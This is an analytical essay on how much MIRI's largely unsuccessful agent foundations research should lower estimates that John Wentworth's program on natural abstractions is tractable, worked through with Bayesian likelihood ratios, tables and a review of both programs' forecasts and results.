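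In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study an inference of this kind. They ask whether scientists may trust a theory more after looking hard for alternatives and finding none. The question matters most in fields like string theory, where direct tests are far out of reach. Their proof depends on the number of possible alternatives, which is unknown. If there are few, a search is more likely to find none, and the existing theory is more likely to be right. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, and so that the theory is right.

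To put this in symbols, let $y_i$ be the probability that there are exactly $i$ alternatives and $t_i$ the chance that the theory is right if there are. Let $d_j$ be the probability that the search has difficulty level $j$, and $f_{ij}$ the chance that it comes up empty at that level with $i$ alternatives to find. If $T$ stands for the theory being right and $F$ for the empty search, then

$$P(T \text{ and } F) - P(T)P(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj})$$

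Having fewer alternatives never lowers $t$ or $f$, so the two differences never have opposite signs and no term is negative. If at least one term is positive, the empty search raises the probability of the theory. A term can be positive only if the observer isn't already certain how many alternatives there are.

The pessimist needs only the first half of the argument. Dawid and colleagues also prove that evidence lowers the expected number of alternative theories if it becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. If we apply this to workable research approaches instead of theories, a failed search for approaches counts against there being any, so the pessimist is right about the direction of the update.

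The proof sets no minimum on how much an empty search for alternatives supports a theory. Its variable for the difficulty of the search covers both how hard the problem is and how clever and well equipped the searchers are. An empty search also makes it more likely that the problem is too complicated for current science, and Dawid and colleagues concede that it may support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

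Suppose there is an even chance that a better approach exists. If it does, capable, independent-minded searchers would miss it with probability 0.2, and searchers who all learned the same way of thinking would miss it with probability 0.9. For an observer who is 90% sure the searchers were independent-minded, $L$ is 0.27, and the chance that a better approach exists falls to 21%. For an observer who is 90% sure they all learned the same way of thinking, $L$ is 0.83, and the chance falls only to 45%. The observers disagree only about the people who did the search. For a group of 10 to 20 people with similar backgrounds, an $L$ near 0.83 seems closer to the truth.

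The pessimist can fairly reply that a problem too hard for anyone who will ever work on it is intractable in practice, even if a workable approach exists. The limits of past researchers therefore weaken the inference from their failure to intractability only where future researchers won't share those limits. It is fairly easy to add researchers and recruit them from different intellectual backgrounds, but much harder to overcome a limit on human ability, which is what Soares and Yudkowsky suspect. Anyone who accepts their diagnosis should be almost as discouraged as if no workable approach existed.

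Applying the argument to research approaches also raises a technical difficulty. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the original defence assumes the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and he proves a more general version of the theorem. The assumption looks doubtful here, since having few workable approaches is a large part of what makes a research problem hard.

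Philosophers have mainly disputed how much support the No Alternatives Argument provides. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the support is significant under starting probabilities that are plausible in a successful research field. Even if Dawid is right, his reply does little to help the pessimist. In particle physics, a record of successful predictions gives some reason to believe that scientists can find the right theory and that few others would fit. Agent foundations has no comparable record, so we have little reason to assume that its researchers would have noticed a better approach.

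History gives another reason to doubt that they would have. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that their successors came to accept, which is known as the problem of unconceived alternatives. The ether is one of many cases that fit this pattern. In *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, Magnus (2009) rejects the charge that the problem is a distraction and argues that it reveals something important about science. If able scientists in mature fields regularly overlook alternatives, a dozen or so people in a young field could easily have done the same.

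The $L$ an observer chooses for the missing approaches overlaps with the $L$ for the missing solution, as the $L$ for missed forecasts did, so the observer should not multiply the two at full value.

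## How much carries over to a similar program

The estimates so far concern the problem MIRI worked on, but Wentworth needs to know what MIRI's record shows about his own. Most of his exchange with Garrabrant was about how far the two problems overlap.

### What MIRI was trying to do

Garrabrant named his three eras of MIRI's work after Yudkowsky (2001–2013), Fallenstein (2014–2016) and himself (from 2017). He believed all three groups were trying to understand roughly the same thing, agency in general. He thought people naturally arrive at this topic by themselves, as Wentworth had, and that each group had not simply learned the goal from the one before.

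Wentworth reviewed the work piece by piece and concluded that the general theory had rarely been the main goal. Yudkowsky's early essays were mostly about how people can think better. Wentworth's clearest examples were tiling agents and proof-based decision theory, two lines of research that relied on formal proof.

Tiling agents pass their goals on to the successors they build. In MIRI's early model, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that works the same way, it would have to trust the successor's proofs in general, because it can't check everything the successor will ever do. Since both use the same proof system, this means trusting its own. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and a later theorem by Löb rules out this kind of self-trust more directly. Yudkowsky announced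 the work in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He described technical ways around the obstacle but said they only partially addressed the underlying puzzles.

Proof-based decision theory uses similar tools to study choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) analyzes programs that play this game once, after reading each other's source code. The simplest such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble for tiling agents, guarantees that two of these programs will prove this about each other and cooperate, even if their code differs. Such a program also never cooperates with one that defects against it.

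Wentworth objected that bacteria don't prove theorems, so nobody who wanted to understand how *E. coli* makes decisions would start with proof systems. To him, the tiling problem looked like a first model of evolution, in which agents that copy themselves are reproducing and small errors in the copies are mutations. Researchers could compare this model with how real organisms evolve. MIRI's version suited little besides a machine that must keep certain guarantees while it rewrites itself.

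Garrabrant thought the poor fit supported his view. If MIRI had cared about one particular kind of agent, he argued, it would have rejected proof-based models for looking so different from that agent. It used them because they were the systems it could say the most about, and it hoped to learn something that applied to all agents. He also thought MIRI's papers gave outsiders a skewed impression, because MIRI was more likely to write up ideas about AI. As he remembered it, *Embedded Agency* did not mention AI until a colleague helped edit it.

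MIRI's documents give some support to each man. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he used first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, because it had useful tools for self-reference, but that it was a poor fit to most real environments. A critic asked why anyone should prefer this model to one that treats a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that he would find it interesting if someone showed how an economy could build another economy while preserving the prices of whatever people value for its own sake. His reply strongly suggests that he was not interested only in theorem-proving machines. Later work also suggests that the logic was not essential. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the tiling problem with agents that weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and sketches some basic positive results.

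But Yudkowsky also gave an engineering reason for using proofs. An AI that rewrites itself many times should not risk disaster with each rewrite. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the system's goals, those goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. This concern is specific to AIs that rewrite themselves. MIRI's 2014 research agenda is even better evidence for Wentworth. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare their task to Claude Shannon's work on the theory of computer chess and say they want to do the same for general intelligence. They then limit the agenda to tools for designing aligned systems rather than intelligent systems in general.

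MIRI seems to have wanted a general theory while choosing its problems according to what a safe, self-modifying AI would need. This is a fair compromise between the two accounts, but MIRI's aims matter less to how much its lack of progress should change one's view of Wentworth's program than whether its work, had it succeeded, would have given him something he needs. A group can do work that another program needs without intending to, and a group that wants a general theory can spend years on a part of it that turns out not to matter.

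Garrabrant also suggested that researchers choose different topics because they have different skills. Proof-based models may have been the most fruitful for Fallenstein but not for Garrabrant or Wentworth. On this account, MIRI and Wentworth took different approaches to the same problem, so an observer should discount MIRI's lack of progress because its approach may have been flawed, not because it worked on a different problem. Wentworth's original complaint, that MIRI asked not quite the right questions in not quite the right ways, covers both the problem and the approach. Someone who applies both discounts should have a separate reason for each.

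### Whether self-reference is the bottleneck

Garrabrant and Wentworth came closest to agreement on reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant proposed that Wentworth was studying agents in general, while MIRI was studying the narrower class of reflective agents. Wentworth said that if he had started out expecting reflection to be the main constraint, he would have followed a path much more like MIRI's.

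Wentworth expects reflection to matter eventually, but he thinks it will be much easier to analyze once researchers understand the simpler parts of agency, beginning with abstraction. *The Plan 2025 Update*, which he wrote with David Lorell, illustrates abstraction with a box of gas. Collisions between the molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help predict what the gas will do. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to use the same few quantities. The example doesn't require the observer to reason about itself.

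Wentworth conceded that the impossibility results in logic are a good reason to expect reflection to be hard. If reflection is the main bottleneck, he will run into it wherever he starts, and MIRI's lack of progress on it after years of work counts almost fully against his program. If abstraction is the bottleneck, MIRI spent much of its time on problems it was unlikely to solve until someone had done the work on abstraction. How much carries over therefore depends on which problem is the bottleneck, a fact about agents that neither man knows.

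MIRI's 2014 agenda gives a rough lower estimate of how much of its time went to the problem that Wentworth considers central. One of the agenda's six topics, realistic world-models, includes ontology identification, the problem of finding the things that a goal refers to inside a machine's model of the world. For example, someone might tell a machine to make diamonds and define diamond by an arrangement of atoms, but the machine's model might describe the world in terms of quantum physics, with no obvious place for atoms. Wentworth later treated "abstraction" and "ontology identification" as names for roughly the same problem. Ontology identification is one of two technical problems under its topic, so if MIRI had divided its time evenly, about a twelfth would have gone to it.

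Garrabrant's "at least half" is therefore right only if much of the other work also led toward what Wentworth needs. Some of it did. Wentworth thought the standard that defines a logical inductor would probably apply even to *E. coli*, and he counted it as part of a general theory, though he doubted it would reveal much about a bacterium that older theorems had not. So a twelfth is surely too low, but whether half is too high depends mostly on reflection.

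### Two ways to count half

Garrabrant's "half as long" halves the effort. With a constant chance of success per researcher-year, this takes the square root of the likelihood ratio:

$$L_{\text{half as long}} = 2^{-E/2M} = \sqrt{L}$$

One could also express a half overlap as a 50% chance that the two programs share the decisive bottleneck. If they do, MIRI's failure counts in full. If they don't, it doesn't count at all, so

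$$L_{\text{perhaps shared}} = 0.5 + 0.5L$$

This formula has the same form as the one for an approach that may be flawed. The table applies both versions to the usual 40 researcher-years and a 50% prior.

| $M$ (researcher-years) | $L$, same thing for half as long | Chance Wentworth's problem is tractable | $L$, even chance of a shared bottleneck | Chance Wentworth's problem is tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
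| 10 | 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.531 | 34.7% |
| 50 | 0.758 | 43.1% | 0.787 | 44.0% |
| 500 | 0.973 | 49.3% | 0.973 | 49.3% |

With no discount, the three chances were 5.9%, 36.5% and 48.6%. The observer's choice of formula barely matters for the two harder problems, but for the optimist with $M = 10$ the results differ by almost 15 percentage points.

To see why they diverge, suppose a friend has lost her keys and you want to know whether they are in the study. If you know she spent half of her search there, a long enough search without success will make you nearly certain they aren't. If you know only that she spent the whole search in either the study or the garage, you can never become that certain, because she may not have looked in the study at all. A short search is weak evidence in either case. Similarly, another 40 fruitless researcher-years would lower the optimist's 20.0% to 5.9%, but the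 34.7% only to 33.4%.

Garrabrant's version is always at least as discouraging, because the square root of $L$ is never more than the average of $L$ and 1. The two versions nearly agree when the evidence is weak. He and Wentworth both thought MIRI's record was weak evidence, so they didn't need to say which version they meant. Someone who expected quick results from MIRI does need to choose, because the lack of results is stronger evidence for them and the versions then differ more.

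#### What the second formula assumes

The formula for a possibly shared bottleneck assumes that MIRI was certain to fail if it was working on a different problem. This is reasonable if the observer knows only that no general theory has appeared, since work on a different problem would not have produced one. But the observer also knows that MIRI did not solve its own problem, which it might have had some chance of solving.

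With $M = 10$, the assumption has a large effect. If MIRI was certain to fail on a separate problem, then after its failure the chance that it was working on one rises from 50% to 65%, so the failure counts somewhat less against Wentworth's program. If MIRI was instead just as likely to succeed on a separate problem as on a shared one, that chance stays at 50%, and the probability that Wentworth's problem is tractable falls to 28%, halfway between the undiscounted 5.9% and the original 50%. With $M = 50$, the probability of tractability falls to 43.2%, close to the 44.0% in the table.

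Even if the programs share no bottleneck, the record may still be somewhat relevant. In Wu's model, failure on one approach changes beliefs about every other, because the difficulty of the problem affects all of them. Foundational problems in a young field may also be hard for a common reason, such as a lack of experiments that could correct mistakes. Suppose such a field is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and that 70% of its problems are tractable if it is favorable and 30% if it is not. With $M = 50$, 40 failed researcher-years on one problem lower the chance that an unrelated problem in the field is tractable from 50% to 48%.

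#### The discount under a log-uniform prior

Under the log-uniform prior, with difficulty between 5 and 5,000 researcher-years, half of MIRI's effort leaves the next 200 researcher-years with a chance of success of

$$\frac{\ln(220/20)}{\ln(5000/20)} = \frac{\ln 11}{\ln 250} = 43\%$$

if the problem is tractable. This compares with 37% when all 40 researcher-years count and 53% when none do. The likelihood ratio is 0.80, which lowers the chance of tractability from 50% to 44%. The square root of the original 0.70 would have been 0.84, so half of the effort provides more than half of the evidence, because halving the total removes only the last doubling.

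#### Putting reflection into the calculation

An observer can combine the two kinds of discount by letting the overlap depend on whether reflection is the main bottleneck. Suppose 90% of MIRI's effort counts if reflection is the main bottleneck, and 20% counts if it isn't. With $M = 50$, the likelihood ratios are 0.61 and 0.90. Someone who thinks reflection is 80% likely to be the bottleneck should average these ratios with weights 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the 50% estimate to 40%. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely should lower the estimate to 46%.

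These two people disagree strongly about what agents are like, yet they end up only six percentage points apart. With $M = 10$, they would end up at 15% and 32%. So the dispute over similarity matters a good deal to people who thought the problem was easy, but little to people who always expected it to take hundreds of researcher-years.

### When one program needs more than the other

If one program needs everything another needs and more, the less demanding program's failure is much stronger evidence against the more demanding one than the reverse. The single overlap number used so far doesn't capture this difference because it works the same in both directions.

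Suppose that one team must solve A and B to reach its goal and a second team needs only A. The first team fails. If A is tractable, let $a$ be the chance that the team would have solved it by now, and let $b$ be the overall chance that it would have solved B. Treating the two as independent, the likelihood ratio for A is

$$L = 1 - ab$$

With $a$ at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.2, $L$ is 0.92, and the chance that A is tractable falls only from 50% to 48%. The harder B is, the less we can learn about A from the failure, because the team would probably have failed anyway. But if outsiders can see that A is still unsolved, $L$ is 0.6 and the chance falls to 37.5%. If the team solved A before getting stuck on B, then A was tractable, even though the team failed overall.

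Wentworth and Garrabrant agreed that their programs are related roughly in this way. Wentworth expected that anyone who solved all of MIRI's problems would have had to develop much of the general theory on the way. He would suspect that a solution to the tiling problem without such progress would fail in practice. He did not expect the reverse. He wrote that researchers could probably understand the agency of *E. coli* without fully understanding that of humans, but not the other way around. Garrabrant accepted this asymmetry.

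Suppose, for example, that the general theory has a 50% chance of being tractable and, if it is, the rest of MIRI's problem also has a 50% chance. MIRI's whole problem then has a 25% chance of being tractable. Let $M$ be 50 researcher-years for either target.

| | Chance the general theory is tractable | Chance MIRI's whole problem is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 25% |
| After 40 researcher-years without solving MIRI's whole problem | 44.0% | 16.1% |
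| After 40 researcher-years without finding a general theory | 36.5% | 18.2% |

MIRI's failure on its problem lowers the general theory's chance of success by six percentage points, less than half the drop from a failed direct attempt on the theory. But a failed attempt on the general theory lowers the chance for MIRI's program almost as much as MIRI's own failure does. The real asymmetry is probably larger, because MIRI's whole problem should take more effort than the general theory, which is only one part of it, and that would make MIRI's failure less surprising.

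This comparison assumes that outsiders see only whether MIRI solved the whole problem, but they can also see that MIRI did not produce a general theory. They can't easily tell how much of MIRI's work was a real attempt at one. If a quarter of it was, the evidence about the theory comes from 10 researcher-years, and with $M = 50$ the 50% falls to 46.5%.

#### Overlap that appears later

Observers can also misjudge what a program needs, because its own researchers may not know yet. In 2021 Wentworth paid little attention to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, although it was part of MIRI's 2014 agenda. He was not convinced that the concept was coherent, and he expected an AI with the right values to provide most of the benefits anyway. By the end of 2022 he had partly changed his mind, as he explained in *The Plan 2022 Update*. A conversation with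 Yudkowsky persuaded him that giving an AI human values would also require solving the main mathematical challenges of corrigibility.

This part of MIRI's work overlapped with his more than he had thought. But when he looked at the old results again, he was unimpressed. He thought people had tried a few hacks that hadn't worked, with little serious effort behind them. On his account, the greater overlap made the failure more relevant to his own work, but the lack of serious effort made it weaker evidence, so the two partly cancel out.

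#### Wentworth's own record

Wentworth's years of work on his own program count as evidence about it without any discount for imperfect overlap. In the 2022 update, he said he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take about eight years, including about three on the core concepts of agent foundations. Four years after the original plan, Wentworth and Lorell reported one major foothold, the theory of natural latents, which describes mathematically the kind of summary that energy provides in the gas example. They called the search for the next foothold wide open.

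Wentworth and Lorell can have put in at most eight researcher-years over that time. With $M = 50$, eight years at full weight are as informative as 16 of MIRI's at half weight, and give an $L$ of 0.90. That is weak evidence, and they do have one solid piece of a theory. Their lack of progress matters more to someone who took the three-year estimate at face value. One commenter on the 2025 update thought progress had been slow compared with how close they believed they were. Another doubted that there was any single theory of concepts to find, and compared the search to looking for the formula for a strong economy. If the second commenter is right, the similar program is in trouble too, because both programs need such a theory.

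### Giving later years more weight

The overlap between the two programs also changed over time. According to Garrabrant, agent foundations was more focused on reflection in 2014, then moved toward the problems described in *Embedded Agency*, and then toward abstraction. Wentworth, too, thought that MIRI's work had come to address the general theory more and more directly. Each year's effort therefore needs its own weight:

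$$E_{\text{eff}} = \sum_t w_t\, e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the number of researcher-years in year $t$, and $w_t$ is the share of that year's work that Wentworth's program needed. The table takes $e_t$ from the earlier reconstruction of MIRI's staffing, without the outside associates, and the values of $w_t$ are guesses.

| Years | Researcher-years on agent foundations | Weight | Weighted researcher-years |
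|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 11.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 2017–2019 | 12 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 2020–2021 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Total | 31.5 | | 15.9 |

The average weight is about a half, consistent with Garrabrant's figure. With $M$ at 50, $L$ is 0.80, and the chance falls from 50% to 44.5%. The last two years account for a quarter of the work and 40% of the evidence. With lower weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the total would be about 10 researcher-years and the chance would fall only to 46%.

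The weight given to each year's work should depend on how similar the programs were then, not on how similar they look now. In the 2022 update, Wentworth wrote that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had all basically converged on the same problem by early that year. A reader who therefore gave a weight of 0.9 to everything since 2013 would count 28 researcher-years and lower the 50% to 40%, even though most of those years came before the convergence. With four researchers, a later year with an overlap of 0.8 adds 3.2 effective researcher-years, compared with 1.2 for an earlier year with an overlap of 0.3.

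Wentworth took the convergence as a sign that the field was settling on the right problem. The convergence would be stronger evidence if the three men had worked in isolation, but he and Garrabrant had discussed the topic online and in person. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that he didn't think Garrabrant had published much on it yet. Wentworth is probably right about where to start if MIRI's researchers turned toward abstraction because they found that their other problems depended on it. But if they did so because they couldn't solve reflection, he may only have put the same obstacle later in his plan.

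Wentworth says he works on "robust bottlenecks", meaning subproblems that many different plans need solved. This is sensible, because the result will be useful even if his own plan changes. It also makes other people's failures more relevant to his work. If abstraction is a bottleneck for most of agent foundations, then the failures of everyone who got stuck on it without recognizing it are some evidence of how hard it is, though much weaker evidence than if they had attacked it directly.

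## Whether the whole update is large or small

To get a single number from MIRI's record, an observer has to apply the adjustments for quality, overlap and approach together:

$$L = (1 - v) + v \times 2^{-kwE/M}$$

The table lists each input and starts from a 50% chance that Wentworth's problem is tractable. MIRI's record is weak evidence under the low values and strong evidence under the high ones. Most of these values come from the ranges in earlier sections. The last two columns change one input at a time to its low or high value and keep the others at their central values.

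| Input | Low | Central | High | Chance tractable, only this input low | Chance tractable, only this input high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years ($E$) | 32 | 40 | 42 | 47.4% | 46.6% |
| Quality factor ($k$) | 0.3 | 1 | 1.9 | 49.0% | 44.3% |
| Share Wentworth needs ($w$) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 48.0% | 44.6% |
| Chance the approach could work ($v$) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| Half-chance effort ($M$) | 500 | 50 | 10 | 49.7% | 38.5% |

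With all five inputs at their central values, $L$ is 0.88 and the probability falls from 50% to 46.8%. With all five low, $L$ is 0.999 and the probability barely changes. With all five high, $L$ is 0.11 and the probability falls to 9.6%.

The low extreme is more believable than the high one. It requires only one assumption, since an $M$ of 500 alone leaves the chance at 49.7%. The high extreme requires five assumptions at once, including that MIRI almost certainly had a workable approach and that four ordinary researchers had an even chance of finishing in two and a half years. So someone who thinks MIRI's record nearly rules out Wentworth's program has to think very highly of MIRI.

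The half-chance effort, $M$, changes the answer most, by about 11 percentage points from one end of its range to the other. Quality changes it by about five points, the approach by four, overlap by between three and four, and the headcount by less than one. $M$ is also the hardest input to estimate from the record, because it depends on how difficult the problem looked before anyone tried it. An observer who gives equal weight to all three values of $M$ gets an average $L$ of 0.83 and a final probability of 45.4%.

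For someone who expected quick results, the approach matters about as much as $M$. The answer in the high case is 9.6%. Lowering $v$ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it to 33.5%, and raising $M$ from 10 to 50 instead raises it to 30.2%. Moving either quality or overlap back to its central value raises it only to about 14%.

The calculation ignores MIRI's partial results. If a result like logical induction is 14% more likely when the problem is tractable but still unsolved than when it is intractable, it cancels the central update. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so even the direction of the total update is uncertain in the central case.

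### The half-chance effort behind Wentworth's forecasts

Wentworth's forecasts, about five years for a roadmap and about three for the core concepts, give some idea of which $M$ he should have used. Turning these times into researcher-years takes several assumptions:

- The forecast is a median: if the problem is tractable, there is an even chance of finishing by then.
- Reaching the forecast milestone counts as solving the problem.
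- Everyone works full time, is as productive as Wentworth, and duplicates nobody else's work.
- Where MIRI's team of four takes part, 80% of its work is relevant, which is the weight used earlier for 2020 and 2021. The team and Wentworth together then supply 4.2 researcher-years a year.

The last column of the next table applies MIRI's record with the other inputs at their central values.

| Forecast | Who does the work | Implied $M$ | Chance tractable after MIRI's record |
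|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Wentworth alone | 3 | 33.6% |
| 3 years | Wentworth and MIRI's team | 12.6 | 40.0% |
| 5 years | Wentworth and MIRI's team | 21 | 43.1% |
| 5 years | 20 people, all on his problem | 100 | 48.3% |

The middle rows seem closest to what he had in mind, since he was counting on MIRI's team and the field had nothing like 20 people on his problem. They imply an $M$ between about 13 and 21, well below the central 50. (If he meant an average instead of a median, every $M$ in the table falls by about 31%.)

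By Wentworth's own forecasts, MIRI's record should have lowered his estimate by seven to ten points, not three. Even that drop assumes an even chance that MIRI's approach could never have worked. If the approach was certainly workable, the 50% falls to 25% or 34% in the middle rows. Wentworth did argue that MIRI's approach was not quite right, so he was consistent. But because he expected fast progress, that argument mattered much more for him than it would for someone who expected the work to take a century.

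### How the forecasts turned out

#### Algorithms within months

In December 2021 Wentworth expected, or at least hoped, to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks represent internally. A year later he wrote that this basically hadn't happened.

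The 2022 update to *The Plan* mentions two attempts to calculate natural abstractions. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, and basically failed. Wentworth had more success with a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. The missed date is weaker evidence than it looks because, by his own account, he spent less time on the work than planned. He said yes to nearly every conference and workshop in the first half of the year and was also training newcomers.

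Wentworth and Lorell tried again in late 2023, with an image editor that would let a user change recognizable things in a picture by adjusting natural latents inside an image-generating network. They took the quickest route at every step, hoping to succeed or at least learn from the failure. After three or four months the editor did not work very well and they had learned little, and Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. He thought it had worked about as well as the handwritten digits, but they had set a higher bar. In 2022 any natural-looking change would have been enough, whereas now they wanted to move one person's head. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024, two and a half years after the original date, he still lacked the regular feedback from practice that the algorithms were supposed to provide.

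In 2022 Wentworth wrote that theory running ahead of schedule while practice ran behind could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. When a commenter reminded him of this two years later, he replied that getting from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected. He was more worried that findings about current networks would not apply to future ones.

#### A paradigm within about five years

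The five years run out in December 2026. In 2022 the forecast seemed to be going well. Wentworth tentatively thought he could see the outline of a shared paradigm, and he gave a 40% chance that the field would converge within one or two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon have a paradigm. He put the chance of a good outcome definitely below 50%, down from above 50% at the start.

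He had also made a weaker forecast, that he would have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it. The 2023 version of *The Plan* provides a standard for judging that forecast. Its medium-term goal is a "grand theorem" connecting two lines of work. One is about which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, and the other is about which structures inside a trained or evolved system represent them. The theorem would show that these internal and external structures tend to match. Researchers could then look inside a network, identify the parts that represent something, and translate them into terms that people understand.

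The work on environments has gone better. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers but never observes directly. They give simple conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's, so that translation is possible, and prove that no more general conditions would guarantee this without further constraints. The result also holds under small errors, which matters because real systems satisfy such conditions only approximately. Wentworth had considered approximation the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics.

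This partial result counts because any method for reading a machine's concepts has to allow for the machine dividing up the world differently. But it assumes that the agents already agree on their predictions, and it does not show where in a network to look. The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes that second line of work as much more open. Wentworth and Lorell list some foundational pieces but say that none directly addresses the core of the problem.

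At the end of 2025, they had part of one half of the theorem and a year left. That hardly counts as a workable paradigm. The forecast for the whole field looks wrong, and Wentworth more or less conceded this two years before the deadline.

#### More attention in the next decade

Garrabrant suggested that the subgoal might get much more attention, and the period he gave has five years left. But the news about MIRI's former team is discouraging. MIRI's leaders considered making the team an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways with it. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied on behalf of several former members to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of AI safety work. AFFINE received relatively small amounts, and one of its organizers said individuals still seemed likely to apply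 for money separately.

The number of researcher-years is surprisingly high, though. Four people worked at MIRI from 2022 to the middle of 2024, for 10 researcher-years. If all four then kept working full time, they added six more by the end of 2025. Weighted at 0.8, those 16 years count as 12.8. Wentworth and Lorell added at most eight, so the total for the four years is at most about 21. The earlier estimate for all of MIRI's work from 2013 to 2021, weighted by relevance, was about 16. Even if the former MIRI team worked only half time after leaving, the total since 2021 is up to about 18.

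So Garrabrant may already be right, mainly because people moved closer to Wentworth's problem and not because many more joined. It is much less clear that this will last without steady funding. AI systems might do some of the work, but in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell expect human understanding to remain the main bottleneck, since people still have to tell real progress from slop.

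The extra attention also makes the lack of a solution stronger evidence against tractability. Adding the former team's 12.8 researcher-years to the 20 relevant ones in the central case lowers $L$ to 0.82 and the chance of tractability to 45.0%.

### How direct evidence compares

If the question is whether Wentworth and Lorell's own approach will work, their eight researcher-years need no discount for a wrong approach or for overlap. The next table compares their lack of a full solution with MIRI's in the central case.

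| $M$ | $L$ from MIRI's 40 researcher-years | $L$ from Wentworth and Lorell's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Eight years of direct evidence should change one's view about as much as forty years of indirect evidence. The two columns measure slightly different things, since MIRI's record is evidence about whether the problem is tractable, while the other program's record is evidence about whether its own approach can solve it. If that approach has only an even chance of being workable, the program's record has an $L$ of 0.95 for tractability when $M$ is 50.

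The direct evidence about Wentworth's program is also more detailed than the evidence from MIRI. Outsiders know what Wentworth promised and by when, what he tried, and which attempts failed. They also know that he found natural latents, which counts in his favor. Most of the argument about MIRI is over whether it was ever trying to get the results he needs.

Wentworth's own estimate changed mostly for reasons that have little to do with tractability. He had hoped a paradigm would bring many more people to the problem, and when he gave up that hope, he assumed he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. In 2024 they thought they would need to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track. If "on track" means an even chance of finishing in time, their actual pace gives them a 16% to 21% chance under the constant-rate model, even if the problem is tractable. Yet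 he also said their results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. These views are compatible, because the problem may be about as hard as he thought, with less time and less help than he was counting on.

### What people disagree about

#### Those who see a small update

Garrabrant thought the update was small because few people had done the work, and Wentworth thought it was small because they had aimed at something else. Kosoy wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach of that kind was doomed. She objects to that reaction and considers MIRI's extreme pessimism overconfident. She thinks our poor understanding of AI and agency is a strong reason for pessimism, but also a reason to stay uncertain about everything else, including how much time is left.

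The formula supports her. To go from 50% to 10%, which is a mild version of "doomed", an observer needs an $L$ of 0.11, which is possible only if MIRI had at least an 89% chance of picking a workable approach. If the observer thinks that chance was 50%, they can't go below 33%, whatever they believe about effort and quality.

Another commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but did not think this applied to all of agent foundations. The commenter was optimistic about several newer lines of research and believed the two men had been aware of only one of them, natural abstractions. This is a good defense of the others, but it helps Wentworth least, because natural abstractions is his program.

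The person on the other side of that exchange argued that MIRI's judgment should carry some weight because MIRI was the first funder of AI safety research, still had plenty of money, and no longer thought this work worth paying for. I agree, but MIRI's main reason was a lack of time, which is only weak evidence that Wentworth's problem is intractable.

#### Those who see a large one

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote that MIRI's agent foundations agenda was "unambiguously a failed project". She judged it as an attempt to complete a formal account of good reasoning and decision-making, precise enough to run as a program. The researchers had made some progress, such as logical induction, but in her view they had not come close to completing the account, and the team had since left. She did not base her judgment on MIRI's failure to build a friendly AI, because she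 thought success was so unlikely from the start that the failure was little evidence.

Although her verdict is harsh, she leaves open whether all such ambitious systems fail, whether MIRI began with the wrong ideas, or whether the ideas were mostly right and the mistake was to rely on recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists to complete them. Only the first possibility would count heavily against every similar program. She also says that she had thought failure likely since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive, and that others had doubted even earlier that a small technical team could finish the philosophy. People who always expected a small team to fail should change their views very little when it does.

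One commenter replied to Taylor that about ten people can't reliably do groundbreaking research in about ten years, and that MIRI did far better than anyone should have expected. This defense is even stronger on the narrower count of about 40 researcher-years. Another commenter thought it odd to dismiss the whole project of reducing reasoning to mathematics, which is at least as old as the Turing machine, because one institute had not solved every open problem in a decade.

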